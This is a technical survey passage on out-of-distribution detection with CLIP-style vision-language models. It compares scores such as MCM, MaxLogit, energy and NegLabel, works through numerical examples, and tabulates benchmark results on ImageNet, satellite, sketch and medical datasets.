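Write *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ for the cosine similarities between a picture and the *n* names on the class list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, compare several standard scores, including these three:

- Maximum softmax probability is the top softmax score from the earlier sections, calculated with CLIP's scaling factor of 100.
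- MaxLogit is 100 times the largest *s*ₖ. It uses the best match and ignores the rest. (A logit is a class's number before the softmax.)
- Energy is log[exp(100 × *s*₁) + … + exp(100 × *s*ₙ)]. It is close to MaxLogit when one name matches much better than the others, and a little higher when several match well. (Some papers put a minus sign in front and reject high values, which comes to the same thing.)

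Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, introduced maximum concept matching (MCM) for CLIP and similar models:

MCM = the largest value of exp(*s*ₖ/τ) / [exp(*s*₁/τ) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how much the softmax magnifies differences. CLIP's scaling factor of 100 corresponds to τ = 0.01, and at that setting MCM is the same as maximum softmax probability. Ming and colleagues used τ = 1. Some later papers, such as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), use the name MCM with τ = 0.01, so it helps to check the temperature before comparing figures from different papers.

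Suppose a picture of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19 with "dog", "cat" and "rabbit". Then exp(0.30), exp(0.20) and exp(0.19) are 1.350, 1.221 and 1.209, which add up to 3.781, so the picture's MCM score is 1.350/3.781 = 0.357. The fox from the earlier example had similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19, so its score is 1.246/3.677 = 0.339. The table adds a third picture that matches all three names well.

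| Picture | Similarities | Maximum softmax probability | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.9999 | 30 | 30.00 | 0.357 |
| Fox | 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.84 | 22 | 22.17 | 0.339 |
| Third picture | 0.30, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.84 | 30 | 30.17 | 0.339 |

All four scores are higher for the dog than for the fox. MaxLogit and energy are at least as high for the third picture as for the dog, because the third picture's best match is just as good. The two softmax scores are the same for the third picture as for the fox, because they depend only on the gaps between similarities.

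With τ = 1, MCM is approximately (1 + best similarity − average similarity)/*n*. The dog's average similarity is 0.23, so the formula gives (1 + 0.07)/3 = 0.357, as before. MCM therefore measures how much the best similarity exceeds the average for the whole list, whereas maximum softmax probability mostly measures how much it exceeds the next-highest similarities.

This matters when a list contains similar classes. Suppose a list has 100 names, and a picture of a husky has a similarity of 0.30 with "husky", 0.295 with "malamute" and 0.18 with each of the other 98. A picture of something not on the list has a similarity of 0.22 with one name and 0.13 with the other 99. The husky should score higher, but maximum softmax probability gives it 0.62 and the unlisted picture 0.99. MCM puts them in the right order, though the difference is tiny (0.01125 and 0.01093). MCM scores are always just above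 1/*n*, so anyone who changes the length of the list also has to change the threshold.

Ming and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the softmax lowers the share of unlisted pictures that are accepted. An unlisted picture must match all the listed names about equally well, except for its best match, and τ must be above a certain limit. They estimate this limit at 0.65 for one of their tests, which is below the τ = 1 they use. However, the estimate uses a threshold that they round to 0.011. If the threshold before rounding were 0.0105, the limit would be about 1.25, and the theorem would no longer cover their setting.

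Their experiments are better evidence. They used four collections of unlisted pictures, which later papers adopted as a standard test: iNaturalist (wild species), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. This table gives the average FPR95 across the four for several class lists.

| Class list | MCM | Largest similarity, no softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 1.7% | 0.1% |
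| Food-101 (dishes) | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-10 (10 varied classes) | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet-20 (20 varied classes) | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet-1k (the standard 1,000 classes) | 42.7% | 69.1% |

The softmax improves rejection a lot on ImageNet but makes it slightly worse on pets. A likely reason is that a picture of any pet matches all the breed names fairly well, so subtracting the average match discards useful evidence. For short class lists and completely unrelated pictures, rejection works well enough with or without the softmax that the choice hardly matters.

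Results also depend on the version of CLIP. With ImageNet's 1,000 class names, Wang and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 76.2% for maximum softmax probability, 52.5% for MaxLogit and 54.8% for energy. Another paper reports 82.2% for energy with a CLIP model of the same size. Wang and colleagues used a version trained on a different image collection, which may explain most of the gap. They also copied MCM's figures from Ming and colleagues instead of running MCM on their own model, so its lead in their table partly reflects a different version of CLIP.

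### Giving the model something else to choose

All of these scores leave the fox with only "dog", "cat" and "rabbit" to match. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of negative words and measure what share of the total match goes to the listed names. Their method is called NegLabel. With *t*ⱼ for the picture's similarity with negative word *j*, the score is

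NegLabel = Σₖ exp(100 × *s*ₖ) / [Σₖ exp(100 × *s*ₖ) + Σⱼ exp(100 × *t*ⱼ)]

Suppose "undergrowth" is a negative word and has a similarity of 0.23 with both the dog picture and the fox picture. With the fox's term for "dog" scaled to 1, its three listed names add up to 1.185 and "undergrowth" adds 2.718, so the fox scores 1.185/3.903 = 0.30. The dog picture matches "dog" much better than "undergrowth", so it scores 0.999. The numerator includes all the listed names, so confusion between a husky and a malamute doesn't lower the score.

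Miller and colleagues got mixed results from random strings of letters. NegLabel uses real words and selects them in four steps:

1. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, which number in the tens of thousands.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns every word and every listed name into an embedding.
3. For each word, the program computes the similarity with every listed name and records the value that only 5% of the names exceed.
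4. It keeps the 10,000 words with the lowest recorded values.

Step 3 uses the 5% mark so that one odd class name can't rule out a good word. With 1,000 listed names, a word can be close to about 50 of them and still count as distant. With three names, the 5% mark is practically the nearest name.

The program then splits the 10,000 words into 100 groups, computes the score separately with each group, and averages the results. This protects listed pictures from accidental matches. Suppose a dog picture happens to have a similarity of 0.33 with one negative word. Its final score would be about 0.05 without groups, but with them only one group's score falls that low, and the average stays around 0.99 if the other words match poorly. The drawback is that an unlisted picture that matches only one negative word also keeps a high average, so the method works best when many negative words match the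 same unlisted picture.

On the ImageNet benchmark, NegLabel has an FPR95 of 25.4%. With randomly chosen dictionary words and no groups, it has 34.8%, which is better than MCM. Selecting the words lowers this to 28.2%, and grouping them lowers it to 25.4%. The calculation adds about a millisecond per picture.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a large vocabulary by counting matches. Suppose each negative word has a 1% chance of matching a picture from a listed class and a 2% chance of matching one from an unlisted class. With 100 words, the expected counts are 1 and 2, and chance can easily reverse their order. With 10,000 independent words, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of only 10 and 14. Real words aren't independent, though, and only a limited number are distant from the listed classes. FPR95 rose slightly to 26.6% with 20,000 words and was 31.7%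 with 50,000.

CLIPN is an attempt to train CLIP to recognize negation. Wang and colleagues first tested whether CLIP could already do this by comparing dog pictures with ordinary and negated texts about dogs and cats, but the similarities all overlapped. They then trained a copy of CLIP's text encoder on negated captions, such as "a photo without a dog", and left the original encoders unchanged. Training lowers a picture's similarity to the negation of its own caption and raises its similarity to the negations of other pictures' captions. It also adjusts the wording of the negation, so the final "no" prompt need not be readable English.

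For each listed class, CLIPN compares the picture's similarity *s*ₖ with the ordinary name and its similarity *r*ₖ with the negated name:

*q*ₖ = exp(*r*ₖ/τ) / [exp(*s*ₖ/τ) + exp(*r*ₖ/τ)]

A high *q*ₖ is evidence that the picture does not show class *k*. Wang and colleagues offer two decision rules. "Competing-to-win" rejects the picture if *q*ₖ for the best-matching class is above 0.5. "Agreeing-to-differ" adds an "unknown" class with probability 1 − Σₖ (1 − *q*ₖ)*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the ordinary softmax score, and rejects the picture if that probability exceeds every *p*ₖ.

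The two rules can give different results. The fox has softmax scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If *q* is 0.6 for "dog" and 0.9 for the other classes, competing-to-win rejects the fox because 0.6 is above 0.5. Agreeing-to-differ gives "unknown" a probability of about 0.65, which is less than the 0.84 for "dog", so it accepts the fox as a dog. If *q* for "dog" were 0.9, both rules would reject the fox.

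Neither rule needs a threshold, which would be convenient in a new setting. But the published FPR95 figures were calculated by turning each rule back into a score with a threshold, so they don't show how the built-in rules perform. In one test of the built-in rule, CLIPN wrongly accepted 45 unlisted pictures, compared with 171 to 666 for maximum softmax probability at three thresholds. That comparison doesn't count the listed pictures that each method rejected, so a method that rejected everything would have got the best possible score, zero.

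CLIPN's extra training is expensive, but Miyai and colleagues point out that nobody has to repeat it for a new class list.

### Faults in NegLabel's choice of words

NegLabel relies on the assumption that a word far from the listed class names is also far from pictures of those classes. Papers from 2026 show that this is often false and correct for it in different ways.

Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, argue that text similarity is an unreliable guide to meaning, so some of the chosen words will really be related to listed classes. They don't try to pick out the unrelated words. They take 12,000 representative words from the dictionary and estimate how much of the match comes from related ones. If a share π of the words is related, then

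average over unrelated words = (average over all words − π × average over related words) / (1 − π)

For example, if the average match is 4 for all words and 6 for related ones, and π is 0.5, the average for unrelated words must be 2. Nobody has labelled which words are related, so Peng and colleagues imitate related words by adding a little random noise to the embeddings of the listed names. They treat π as a setting and use 0.5. The correction lowers FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4% and needs no labelled pictures.

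The correction may not suit a short list. A clear picture of a dog matches "dog" far better than it matches the average dictionary word, so the subtraction can produce a negative estimate. The rest of the formula outweighs this when the list has 1,000 names, but with only three, the published formula would give the picture a negative score and reject it unless the developer sets a minimum value. A π of 0.5 would also be far too high for a list of three animals, since most dictionary words have nothing to do with them.

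*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to CLIP's training, which compares pictures with texts but never texts with each other. In one example, NegLabel had selected "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, as a negative word, and a picture from the listed class "Triceratops" matched it better than the correct name. In other cases, no single negative word matches better than the correct name, but many weak matches together outweigh it.

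Their method, InterNeg, averages the embeddings of 16 labelled pictures for each listed class and measures each dictionary word's distance from those averages. A word qualifies only if it is farther from every class's average than that class's own name is. InterNeg keeps the 2,000 qualifying words that exceed those distances by the most.

By itself, this better selection lowers FPR95 only from 25.4% to 24.1%, so the fault seems real but minor. InterNeg gets most of its improvement by also learning from incoming pictures. When a picture's score is very low, the program treats it as unlisted and creates a new negative "word" for it by adjusting a placeholder in the phrase "a photo of …" until the text embedding lines up with the picture. The result doesn't need to be a real word. Together, the two parts lower FPR95 to 14.0%.

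Learning from incoming pictures can also lead the program to reject listed classes, because some pictures with very low scores are unusual examples of those classes. A blurry dog can produce a negative word that means "blurry dog", which the program then uses to reject more dogs. To prevent this, *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps new words away from the average pictures of the listed classes. It also changes the grouping so that the negative side of the score doesn't grow just because the vocabulary does.

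In its tests of the separate parts, learning new words without any of the safeguards gave an FPR95 of 44.3%, much worse than plain NegLabel. Grouping lowered this to 24.0%, randomly shuffling the words among the groups lowered it to 9.9%, and the penalty lowered it further to 6.7%. Shuffling probably helps so much because it spreads the learned words over all the groups. Without it, they are concentrated in a few groups and barely affect the average.

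### Results on the ImageNet benchmark

The next table shows average results with ImageNet's 1,000 class names and the four standard collections of unlisted pictures. All the methods use a CLIP model of the same size. Two of them, CSP and AdaNeg, also appear in Xu and colleagues' comparison. CSP enlarges NegLabel's vocabulary, and AdaNeg stores features of incoming pictures.

| Method | What it uses besides the class names | FPR95 | AUROC |
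|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 42.7% | 0.908 |
| CLIPN | Extra training on captioned web pictures | 31.1% | 0.931 |
| NegLabel | A dictionary | 25.4% | 0.942 |
| Peng and colleagues' correction | A dictionary | 22.4% | 0.945 |
| CSP | An enlarged dictionary | 17.5% | 0.958 |
| AdaNeg | A dictionary and incoming pictures | 18.9% | 0.967 |
| InterNeg | A dictionary, incoming pictures and 16 labelled pictures per class | 14.0% | 0.974 |
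| TINS | A dictionary, incoming pictures and 16 labelled pictures per class | 6.7% | 0.985 |

FPR95 fell by about 84% between MCM in 2022 and TINS in 2026, and part of that drop came from using more information. InterNeg, for example, needs 16,000 labelled pictures for ImageNet. Xu and colleagues list it among methods that involve "no training on ID or extra data", which is true in the sense that nobody retrains CLIP. Miyai and colleagues call a method "few-shot" if it uses a few labelled pictures at any stage, a definition that covers both InterNeg and TINS. Fewer pictures are needed when there are fewer classes. The InterNeg and TINS papers both found that four pictures per class were nearly enough, so a farmer with three kinds of animal would need about a dozen.

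CSP's 17.5% is the best figure in the table for a user who has only class names. Peng and colleagues present their correction as the state of the art, but they leave CSP out of their main comparison.

NegLabel's FPR95 varies widely between the collections. It is 1.9% on iNaturalist, 20.5% on SUN, 35.6% on Places and 43.6% on Textures. The iNaturalist figure depends on the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, it rose to 65.4%, while the figures for SUN and Places changed by less than 4 points. WordNet contains a great many plant and animal names that common vocabulary lacks. NegLabel therefore works well when the dictionary covers whatever turns up, which a user in an unfamiliar place can't be sure of.

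Results for methods that learn from incoming pictures also depend on the mix and order of those pictures. Yang and colleagues tested TINS on the four unlisted collections one after another, without resetting it. FPR95 was 9.6% with its buffer, which keeps some older learned words in reserve, and 14.1% without it. Xu and colleagues varied the share of unlisted pictures and found that InterNeg stayed ahead of AdaNeg even with 1,000 listed pictures for every unlisted one. That mix is closer to real use, but the most extreme tests contained only 10 unlisted pictures, so a single picture changed FPR95 by 10 percentage points.

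InterNeg and TINS may look somewhat better here than they would elsewhere, because the researchers chose some of their settings using results from this same benchmark. They report that performance is stable over a wide range of settings, which makes this less of a concern.

Some tests replace photographs of the listed classes with unusual-looking pictures of the same kinds of class. On ImageNet-Sketch, MCM's FPR95 rises to about 70%, while NegLabel's is 27.4%, hardly worse than on photographs. Jiang and colleagues attribute NegLabel's result to its adding up the match scores for all the listed names. A sketch of a husky may match several breeds equally well, but it still matches dogs much better than most other things.

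TINS does better on sketches than on photographs, with an FPR95 of 2.0% on sketches. This is suspicious, because CLIP classifies sketches less accurately. In this test the listed pictures are sketches and most of the unlisted ones are photographs, so a program that learns from the incoming pictures can do well just by telling sketches from photographs. That wouldn't work for a camera that moves from day to night, since the listed and unlisted animals would both be in the dark.

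### Unlisted inputs that resemble listed classes

The four standard collections are mostly easy cases, because a kitchen or a striped fabric doesn't look much like a dog. The OpenOOD benchmark separates "far" unlisted pictures from "near" ones, whose classes resemble those on the list. The ImageNet results below come from Yang and colleagues. The LAPT method trains its prompts, starting from negative words.

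| Method | FPR95, far | FPR95, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.5% | 79.0% | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| NegLabel | 23.7% | 69.5% | 0.949 | 0.752 |
| LAPT | 24.9% | 58.9% | 0.943 | 0.826 |
| InterNeg | 17.0% | 65.4% | 0.967 | 0.822 |
| TINS | 13.0% | 57.9% | 0.969 | 0.827 |

Progress on the near pictures has been much slower. TINS still accepts 58% of them, and it is only slightly better than LAPT.

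NegLabel's selection rule probably contributes to this. The most useful negative word for catching a fox is "fox", but its embedding is likely to be close to that of "dog", so step 4 would tend to discard it. Choosing negative words farther from the list makes the classifier less likely to reject real dogs, but also less likely to reject animals that look like them.

Results are better with short class lists. Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-10 as the class list and ImageNet-20 as the unlisted pictures, with pairs of similar classes such as dog and wolf. MCM's FPR95 was 5.0%, or 12.9% with the roles reversed. Of these benchmarks, this one is the most similar to the fox example, but the 5.0% is an average over 20 unlisted classes. If all the classes had equally many pictures, a program could accept every wolf, reject all the other unlisted pictures, and still have an FPR95 of 5%.

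A longer class list makes such cases harder. Jiang and colleagues found an FPR95 of 60.0% for MCM and 40.2% for NegLabel with ImageNet-100 as the class list and ImageNet-10 as the unlisted pictures.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built what may be the hardest test so far from mistakes in ImageNet. In an earlier project, reviewers had rechecked all 50,000 validation pictures and found 2,597 that they couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes. For the new test, at least two people examined each of these, using a chat model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes. The team kept the 655 pictures that clearly showed something outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did belong to a listed class, and the team couldn't settle the remaining 980.

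Every combination of model and score in their tests had an FPR95 of at least 51%. They tested eight fixed-class models with 21 scores each, and eight CLIP-style models with scores that included NegLabel but not InterNeg or TINS. For at least one CLIP-style model, the best of seven scores that use only the listed names accepted 87.0% of the unlisted pictures.

As in Miller and colleagues' test, the listed and unlisted pictures come from the same source. The unlisted ones are also unusually difficult, because human checkers had accepted each one as an example of a listed class. More than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or species. An FPR95 of 51% is therefore a fair estimate for the inputs most likely to fool a classifier, but too pessimistic for the rest.

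The dataset also gives a rough idea of how common unlisted inputs can be. At least 1.3% of ImageNet's validation pictures belonged to no class on its list, even though people had collected and checked them to fit it, which nobody does for the pictures a camera takes in a field.

These improvements don't fully answer Li and colleagues' objection that many scores measure doubt about which listed class fits. MCM still compares the input only with the listed names. NegLabel and its successors test whether something else fits better, but they need a word for it or must have already received pictures of it.

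### Object detectors

An object detector can give an unlisted object the wrong name or miss it altogether. *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a street scene where the list contains only "car", "traffic light" and "traffic sign". The detector may label some other object as one of these, or draw no box around it, and without a box there is no score to compare with a threshold. OOVDet adds an "out-of-vocabulary" class and trains it on substitutes for unlisted objects. The substitutes are text embeddings generated at the edges of the regions occupied by the listed names, and the parts of the training pictures about which the model is most uncertain. Su and colleagues report that it finds more of the unlisted objects, improving recall by 4.77% to 8.70%. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) adapts negative words to two detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO. Zhang and colleagues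 found many of NegLabel's dictionary words meaningless, so they ask a language model for things that look like the listed objects but mean something different. Compared with the baseline detector, this lowered FPR95 by 11.4% on COCO and 25.5% on OpenImages, another collection of everyday pictures. NegAS scores only the boxes the detector has drawn, so it can't recover an object that the detector missed. It also needs training pictures with labelled boxes for a fixed list of classes, so a user who changes the list would have to collect new pictures and tune the detector again.

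## Tests of rejection scores in new domains

The ranking of rejection scores on ImageNet often doesn't hold in other domains, such as birds, satellite images or X-rays. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, which tested seven scores on 17 datasets. Most of the progress in the last section was on ImageNet's class list, which few users will ever need, so a score's ranking there may be a poor guide to choosing one for another domain.

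### Seven scores on seventeen datasets

The researchers changed the listed classes and their pictures and kept nearly everything else the same. They scored every picture with a single CLIP model, without retraining it. They put each class name into the same photo template, except for NegLabel, where they used the wording from its original paper. For 14 of the datasets, the unlisted pictures came from one shared pool of photographs normally used with ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, whose pictures are very small, they used the usual collections of unlisted pictures.

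Five of the scores need only the class names: maximum softmax probability, MaxLogit, energy, MCM and GL-MCM, which adds a score similar to MCM for small patches of the picture. Mahalanobis distance also needs a batch of unlabelled pictures of the listed classes, and NegLabel also needs its dictionary. The energy score here leaves out CLIP's scaling factor of 100, so it is almost the same as the picture's average similarity to all the listed names.

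The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of the datasets. A score that gave every picture a random number would get 95.

| Dataset | Max. softmax | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
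| Paintings | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 83 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

(The mean and worst rows leave out a dataset of textures, because the shared pool contained pictures from the same source.)

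MCM beats MaxLogit by 14 points on ImageNet but loses to it by 21 on birds. Mahalanobis distance has the best average but is worse than random on ImageNet. Every score exceeds 80% on at least one dataset. Implementation errors probably don't explain the reversals, since the researchers' versions of MCM and NegLabel came within about a point of the published figures on the older ImageNet test.

Some of the worst figures may be too pessimistic, though. De la Jara and colleagues left pictures in the shared pool even when they belonged to a class on the list being tested. The paintings, sketches and clip art come from DomainNet, which has hundreds of everyday classes such as "flower" and "tree", and the pool includes photographs of wild plants. A program that accepts one of those plants as a flower is right, but the test counts this as an error. Without the DomainNet pictures, MaxLogit's worst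 result would be 75%, but the worst result for each of the other six scores would still be above 80%.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two quantities. Level is the similarity between a picture and its best-matching class name. Sharpness is how far that similarity exceeds the average for the whole list. (Their full definition of sharpness also covers how much one region of the picture stands out from the rest.)

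A softmax score ignores level. If a constant *a* is added to every similarity, then

exp((*s*₁ + *a*)/τ) / Σₖ exp((*s*ₖ + *a*)/τ) = [exp(*a*/τ) × exp(*s*₁/τ)] / [exp(*a*/τ) × Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ)]

= exp(*s*₁/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ)

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between similarities, so the third picture in the last section's example (0.30, 0.28, 0.27) had the same scores as the fox (0.22, 0.20, 0.19), even though its similarities are all 0.08 higher. MaxLogit uses only the highest similarity and ignores how far below it the others are.

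The invented numbers below show why different class lists need different signals.

| Class list | Picture | Level | Average similarity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | A listed bird | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Bird species | A truck | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet | A listed dog | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | An unlisted plant | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Types of land seen from above | A satellite image of farmland | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
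| Types of land seen from above | A river photographed from its bank | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

A bird matches all the bird names fairly well, so its best match hardly stands out, while a truck matches none of them. The level of the match scores separates birds from trucks almost perfectly, which fits MaxLogit's FPR95 of 2%. It wouldn't help much with a bird species missing from the list, since that bird would match the other bird names well too.

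ImageNet's class names are so varied that a picture from a listed class usually matches one name clearly, while a picture from an unlisted class may match many names weakly. On ImageNet, the better signal for rejection is therefore sharpness, meaning how far the best match stands out from the rest.

On satellite images, sharpness usually ranks pictures in the wrong order. CLIP's training pictures were mostly ordinary photographs, and a satellite image doesn't match any name clearly. In a larger run of the test, MCM's AUROC on EuroSAT was 0.20, so an ordinary photograph outscored a satellite image in four comparisons out of five. De la Jara and colleagues class EuroSAT as a dataset where level works, but MaxLogit accepted 61% of the unlisted pictures, against 22% for energy. The average match seems more useful here than the best one, perhaps because a satellite image matches all the land types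 a little.

The length of the list also matters. When the researchers took random subsets of ImageNet's classes, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the subsets grew. That agrees with Ming and colleagues' results, in which the softmax helped a lot with 1,000 names and slightly hurt with pet breeds. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) also fits this pattern. It reports FPR95 close to zero for MaxLogit in several tests from a suite with specialised lists of pets, cars, birds and dishes. A user who keeps adding names to a list may eventually need a different score, even if the camera and the model stay the same.

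### Changing only the model

De la Jara and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, two newer vision-language models. They used the five scores that need only class names and averaged the DomainNet styles into one result, which left 13 comparisons. In seven of them, which score performed best depended on the model.

Some of these changes make little practical difference. On ImageNet, GL-MCM did best with CLIP and MCM did best with SigLIP 2, but a user who kept GL-MCM after switching to SigLIP 2 would lose less than 4 points. On handwritten digits, the same score did best with both models, but the choice of score mattered far more with SigLIP 2. MCM's FPR95 rose from 31.5% with CLIP to 88.9% with SigLIP 2, while MaxLogit's fell from 23.4% to 10.0%.

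Despite the reversals, MaxLogit had the lowest mean FPR95 of the five scores with all three models over the 13 comparisons: 41.3% with CLIP, 31.1% with SigLIP 2 and 27.1% with PE-Core. It would be a reasonable first choice for somebody with a short, specialised list of classes and no local pictures to test on, although it was a poor choice for ImageNet with CLIP.

Level also means different things in different models. Luo and colleagues set a threshold for each of their 37 models so that about 95% of 2,000 background pictures fell below it, even on their best match among 553 names. The share of test pictures whose match with their own name exceeded the threshold ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% across the models. In the weakest models, a correct match was barely distinguishable from an accidental one, so a rejection score based on level alone would be of little use.

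The wording of the names may also cause reversals, but De la Jara and colleagues didn't vary it. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that rejection with models like CLIP is robust to ordinary image noise but highly sensitive to how the prompts are phrased.

### NegLabel away from ImageNet

Jiang and colleagues reported that NegLabel works well with several vision-language models, but those tests all used ImageNet's class list. In De la Jara and colleagues' main comparison, NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST.

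NegLabel is supposed to choose negative words to suit the class list, but it chose nearly the same words for every list. Between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words it selected for the other lists were also in its ImageNet selection. Most of the dictionary's tens of thousands of words are far from any class list, so the selection changes little when the list changes. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that the dictionary covers the kinds of things that appear in ImageNet tests better than it covers other settings.

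MNIST needs another explanation as well, because its unlisted pictures include clothes, animals and scenes, and the dictionary has plenty of words for those. The digits themselves may be the problem. CLIP read only 38% of them correctly in this study, so a handwritten 7 probably matches many dictionary words about as well as it matches its own name. Listed pictures then get low scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be very low.

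NegLabel did better than MCM on all 14 datasets that used the shared pool, including satellite images and paintings. It did worse only on the three datasets that had small pictures and their own unlisted collections. The study therefore doesn't show that NegLabel fails whenever it is used outside ImageNet, and its results can't separate the effect of the listed pictures from that of the unlisted ones.

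Other researchers disagree about the small pictures. The three tests below all used the CIFAR-100 class list, CLIP models of the same size, and much the same unlisted pictures.

| Test | Measure | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Jara and colleagues | FPR95, all unlisted pictures | 82.4% | 88.7% |
| *COOkeD* | AUROC, far unlisted pictures | 0.791 | 0.668 |
| Xu and colleagues | AUROC, far unlisted pictures | 0.760 | 0.897 |

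Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, agree with De la Jara and colleagues that NegLabel is worse here, but Xu and colleagues found it much better. Nobody has explained the disagreement, which could come from differences in prompts or in how the programs enlarge the small pictures. If such details can reverse a ranking, a published ranking is weak evidence about anyone else's system.

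### Test pictures on the wrong side

Rankings also depend on whether the "unlisted" test pictures are really unlisted. Suppose a test has 1,000 of them, but 200 show something on the list. A perfect score would accept about 190 of those 200, because it accepts 95% of listed pictures, so its measured FPR95 would be 19%. As scores improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are correct acceptances.

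Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found this problem in popular tests for ImageNet. Removing the mislabelled pictures cut the measured FPR by more than half in some cases. It helped Mahalanobis distance more than the top softmax score, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between them. In one collection, more than 85% of a strong detector's supposed errors contained an object from a listed class. (These were fixed-class models, but the fault is in the pictures and affects any model.)

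*ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes two ways an unlisted collection can contain listed classes. A whole category can overlap with a listed class, as "hayfield" does with "hay", or a listed object can appear by chance, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. An even clearer case is a photograph that De la Jara and colleagues found in both ImageNet's validation set and the igloo category of Places, one of the four standard unlisted collections. The two copies differ only slightly, because of compression, so no score could sensibly accept one and reject the other. The researchers don't estimate how many such duplicates exist.

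When users edit a multi-use classifier's class list, they have to check the test pictures again, because some may belong to the new classes. *OpenOOD* (2022) removed 1,207 pictures from one collection because they belonged to CIFAR-10's classes, but had to remove 2,502 to use the same collection with CIFAR-100's list.

Careful cleaning still leaves open how hard a test should be. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong fixed-class model on several cleaned collections, using whichever of 21 rejection scores worked best on each. FPR95 was 12.2% on a combination of older collections, 16.9% on NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues had built by hand, and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' own pictures, which had fooled human labellers, it was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

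### New classes in the same kind of picture

In De la Jara and colleagues' satellite test, Mahalanobis distance perfectly separates satellite images from photographs taken on the ground. But someone who sorts satellite images seldom receives such a photograph and is more likely to receive a satellite image of a kind of land they forgot to list.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested both cases with PatternNet, a collection of satellite images. They listed 19 of its 38 classes and used the rest as near unlisted pictures. The far ones came from unrelated collections. These are the AUROC values:

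| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.719 | 0.868 |
| NegLabel | 0.659 | 0.985 |
| Small fixed-class model trained on labelled satellite images | 0.949 | not comparable |

NegLabel is excellent at spotting pictures from outside the field but worse than MCM at spotting new types of land. On a similar test with textures, none of the methods that used CLIP alone reached 0.70 for near pictures. The trained model did much better on satellite images, but it needs labelled examples of every class. The researchers' own method averages the trained model's answers with CLIP's, so it needs those examples too.

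Medical images are harder still. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave an eye-disease model two classes, healthy and diabetic retinopathy, and tested it on images of eyes with glaucoma or macular degeneration. MCM's AUROC was 0.54, barely above the chance level of 0.5, and MaxLogit's was 0.40, which is worse than chance. With only two classes, MCM measures only how strongly the model favors one over the other, and the model can strongly favor one even when the image shows a different disease.

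Some of these models had trouble rejecting even ordinary photographs. A pathology model separated them from tissue images with an AUROC of 0.83 using MaxLogit and 0.52 using MCM. A second model, UniMedCLIP, did better with MCM (0.63) than with MaxLogit (0.47). More detailed prompts describing the disease raised MCM's AUROC for new diseases to between 0.63 and 0.71, which is still far from reliable.

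Studies of fixed-class medical models have had similar results. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 scores on tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans. Scores based on the model's internal features generally did best, whereas scores based on class probabilities did slightly better on ImageNet. One classifier of surgical instruments labelled unfamiliar robotic tools as "grasper" with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% when it gave that label to pictures of instruments it had a class for.

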